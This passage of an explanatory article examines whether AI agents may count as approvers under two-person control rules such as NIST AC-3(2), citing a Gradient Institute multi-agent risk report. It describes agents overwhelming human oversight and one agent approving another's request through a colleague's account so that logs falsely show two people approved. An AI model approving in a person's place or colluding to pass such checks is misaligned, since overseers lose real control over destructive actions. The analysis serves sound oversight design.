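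Conventus Law describes Singapore's framework, among several others, as non-binding. According to Tan (2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*), the government said in October that its existing guidelines applied to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's analysis for Australia's industry department, distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation has less control in each successive setting. If a supplier's agent asks to delete a volume, the volume's owner can require approval from its own staff, but it can't ensure that a person at the supplier reviewed the request.

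Reid and colleagues write that the software around a model may provide approval checkpoints. They make no policy recommendations, so their analysis doesn't require a company to use one approver or several. They also warn that agents may overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene.

### Whether an agent can be one of the two

A rule such as AC-3(2) can cover an agent's commands without new wording, because it applies to the command, whoever issues it. If an agency lists deleting production volumes under the rule, its system must get approval from two authorised individuals before an agent deletes one.

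Who counts as an individual is less certain. NIST's catalogue uses a broader term, "subject", for a user or a process acting on a user's behalf, which would include an agent. For dual authorization, however, NIST wrote "individuals" and gave "two-person control" as another name. The natural reading is that both must be people, though the provision doesn't expressly exclude software. The wording therefore suggests that an agency that had adopted the rule for system changes could not count Copilot's approval on GitHub as one of the two. The EU's phrase "natural persons" clearly excludes an agent, but that requirement applies only to biometric identification.

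When agents use people's accounts, the log may not show whether a rule limiting approval to people was followed. If an engineer's agent makes a request and a colleague's agent approves it, the log shows two authorised individuals, and an auditor who checks only the names will find nothing wrong. NIST's provision doesn't state whether a person may delegate an approval to an agent.

An organisation can settle both questions in its own policy by requiring each approver to be a person who has examined that particular request. In the volume example, the storage system would then have to reject a vote from the colleague's agent, even though it came from the colleague's account.
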